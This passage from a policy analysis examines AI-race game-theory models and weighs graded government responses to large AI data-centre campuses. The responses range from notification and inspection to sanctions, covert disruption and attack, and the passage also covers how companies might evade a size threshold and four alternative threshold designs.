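*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how certain the states are about what superintelligence requires. Racing is most likely to be the only stable outcome when the two are almost level. The paper calls this "preemption", although it means racing rather than attacking. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither state can be confident of winning. A government that exaggerated the threat from its rival's commercial campuses could therefore make the race look closer than it was and a pause harder to achieve.

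Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a gloomier result. In simplified form, let the first state to deploy a powerful AI gain V₁ and the second gain V₂, and let both expect the same loss L from a possible catastrophe. The advantage of going first is then

(V₁ − L) − (V₂ − L) = V₁ − V₂

Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that a state which waits will suffer from its rival's catastrophe anyway. Each state therefore faces the same loss whether it goes first or waits, so even an enormous loss does not discourage it from going first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a pause makes catastrophe less likely, so fear can lead to restraint. Tan also finds that verification slows a race during development but adds instability near the end, when a state might try to break out.

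*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts by modelling the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Growth is highest when both cooperate, but each does better by working against the other, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Allowing pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable, while growing risks from misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

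These models are more useful for understanding motives than for setting a threshold, because both states in them are potential competitors for advanced AI. They don't cover false alarms about a company with no advanced AI project.

Exercises with human players also suggest that beliefs about the AI race affect how aggressively governments act. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes resort to military action. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants who thought that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive American response, one that would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players risk nothing in a game, so these results are only suggestive, but they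 imply that the same campus could alarm one administration and cause little concern in the next.

Reassurance is one way to influence such beliefs. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The two main obstacles they identify are that breaking a promise may do the United States much less harm once AI has made it far more powerful, and that the officials who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. They think restraint is hard to make credible if a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. It is more feasible if the rival is unsure, because Washington then only has to keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack.

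If reassurance made Beijing think that a miss would be five times worse than a false alarm, rather than 20 times, then under the earlier decision rule it would act only when the probability of danger was above about 17 per cent, rather than about 5 per cent.

Private ownership may reassure a rival less than Americans expect. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

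### How companies might respond

A company that took the threat seriously could change its plans, and most of the likely changes would make the threshold less useful as a warning.

The easiest response to a threshold is to build just below it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, and navies were soon building cruisers of about that size. If the threshold were one gigawatt of IT power, companies might build 950 MW campuses, which outsiders could not reliably distinguish from campuses above the threshold. With the same chips as Abilene, such a campus would still have nearly 1.2 million H100e.

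A company could also split a campus in two. Each half could serve customers or run AI systems that do research, even without a fast link to the other. The builders of a dangerous project would be more willing than an ordinary company to pay for duplicate substations and staff, but a split would still be weak evidence of evasion. DeepSeek may spread its planned gigawatt across several sites because that is the quickest way to get that much power.

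Fewer alarms would not necessarily mean the threshold was working. If half of the dangerous campuses and half of the ordinary ones flagged in the earlier example shrank below the threshold, the number of alarms would halve. Each remaining alarm would still have only a 4 per cent chance of being true, and the government would miss ten or eleven dangerous projects instead of one.

A threshold based on territory would not cover a campus built abroad, such as Stargate UAE. American policy encourages companies to build abroad, so a foreign campus is not a sign of evasion. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommends promoting American AI infrastructure around the world while protecting the country's lead.

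If a government exempted existing campuses, companies might also rush to finish theirs before the rule took effect, and the rush could look like a race for dominance. Many companies might ignore a threat they did not believe. The threshold would then catch as many dangerous projects as before and raise as many false alarms.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A government has many options between ignoring an alarm and bombing a campus. The minimum probability of danger that would justify each option depends on the harm it would do to an ordinary site and its chance of stopping a dangerous project. The table applies the earlier decision rule and sets the harm from a miss at 1,000 units. For example, the minimum for sanctions is 20 ÷ (20 + 0.2 × 1,000), or about 9 per cent. The harm values and chances of success are illustrative.

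| Response | Cost if the site is harmless | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | Minimum probability of danger | Evidence that would be enough in the earlier examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the rival that a site has crossed the line | 0.1 | 2% | 0.5% | Size alone (4%) |
| Ask questions about the site | 0.5 | 5% | 1% | Size alone (4%) |
| Request an inspection | 2 | 10% | 2% | Size alone (4%) |
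| Impose sanctions | 20 | 20% | 9% | Size and one test (24 to 38%) |
| Disrupt the site covertly | 100 | 40% | 20% | Size and one test (24 to 38%) |
| Attack the site openly | 1,000 | 50% | 67% | Size and two independent tests (91%) |

Size alone is enough to justify the three responses that only require communication, though even that depends on how common dangerous projects are. If only 0.5 per cent of campuses were dangerous rather than 2 per cent, an alarm based on size would have about a 1 per cent chance of being correct. That would justify a notification and perhaps some questions, but not a request for an inspection.

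The figure for covert disruption applies only if the operation stays secret. Suppose instead that the rival has a one in ten chance of discovering it, and that the resulting conflict would do as much harm as a miss, whether or not the site was dangerous. This adds an expected loss of 100 units and doubles the minimum probability to 40 per cent. One additional test would no longer be enough. Sanctions are easier to reverse than sabotage, but a rival could see repeated sanctions on harmless companies as economic warfare.

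Asking questions about a site can also improve the evidence. If 90 per cent of ordinary sites and 30 per cent of dangerous ones gave an answer that stood up to checking, a good answer would reduce the probability of danger from 4 to about 1 per cent. A poor answer or none would raise it to 21 per cent, enough for sanctions in the table but not for an attack.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that hostile acts that use AI but fall short of war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between. A government could reduce this risk by requiring new evidence of danger before each more severe response. It should not count a rival's hardening of its data centres as new evidence if the hardening began after the government's own threat.

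### Four alternative designs

Governments could exchange lists of large commercial campuses before construction begins, giving each site's location, owner, planned power and main users. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. The alarm would then be a large campus missing from the list. If 95 per cent of the large ordinary campuses in the earlier example were listed but only half of the dangerous ones were, a missing campus would have a 28 per cent chance of being dangerous. The main weakness is that the other half of the dangerous projects would be on the list. A company could start a recursion at an accurately declared campus that also served customers.

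A threshold that only triggered talks would do little harm if it mistook a commercial campus for a threat. But a recursion might take only months, and a state could stall with incomplete answers until the recursion was finished. A deadline would discourage stalling only if missing it had consequences, and the threshold would then trigger more than talks.

A relative threshold, set at twice the capacity of the largest known site, would currently be about 3 million H100e, and no known campus in either country would exceed it. It would keep up with commercial growth, but companies could also raise it by building. If each new record campus had 1.9 times the capacity of the last, the fifth would have nearly 25 times the capacity of today's largest, and none of the five would have triggered an alarm. A recursion at a campus that only matched the record would not trigger one either.

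A threshold that combined size with evidence of use would be the most accurate of the four designs and the only one that could justify a severe response. Its main problem is that the best evidence comes from inspectors, sensors or people inside the site, and a rival would allow them in only if relations were good enough. The design would therefore work worst in a crisis, when the government making the threat would be most tempted to attack.
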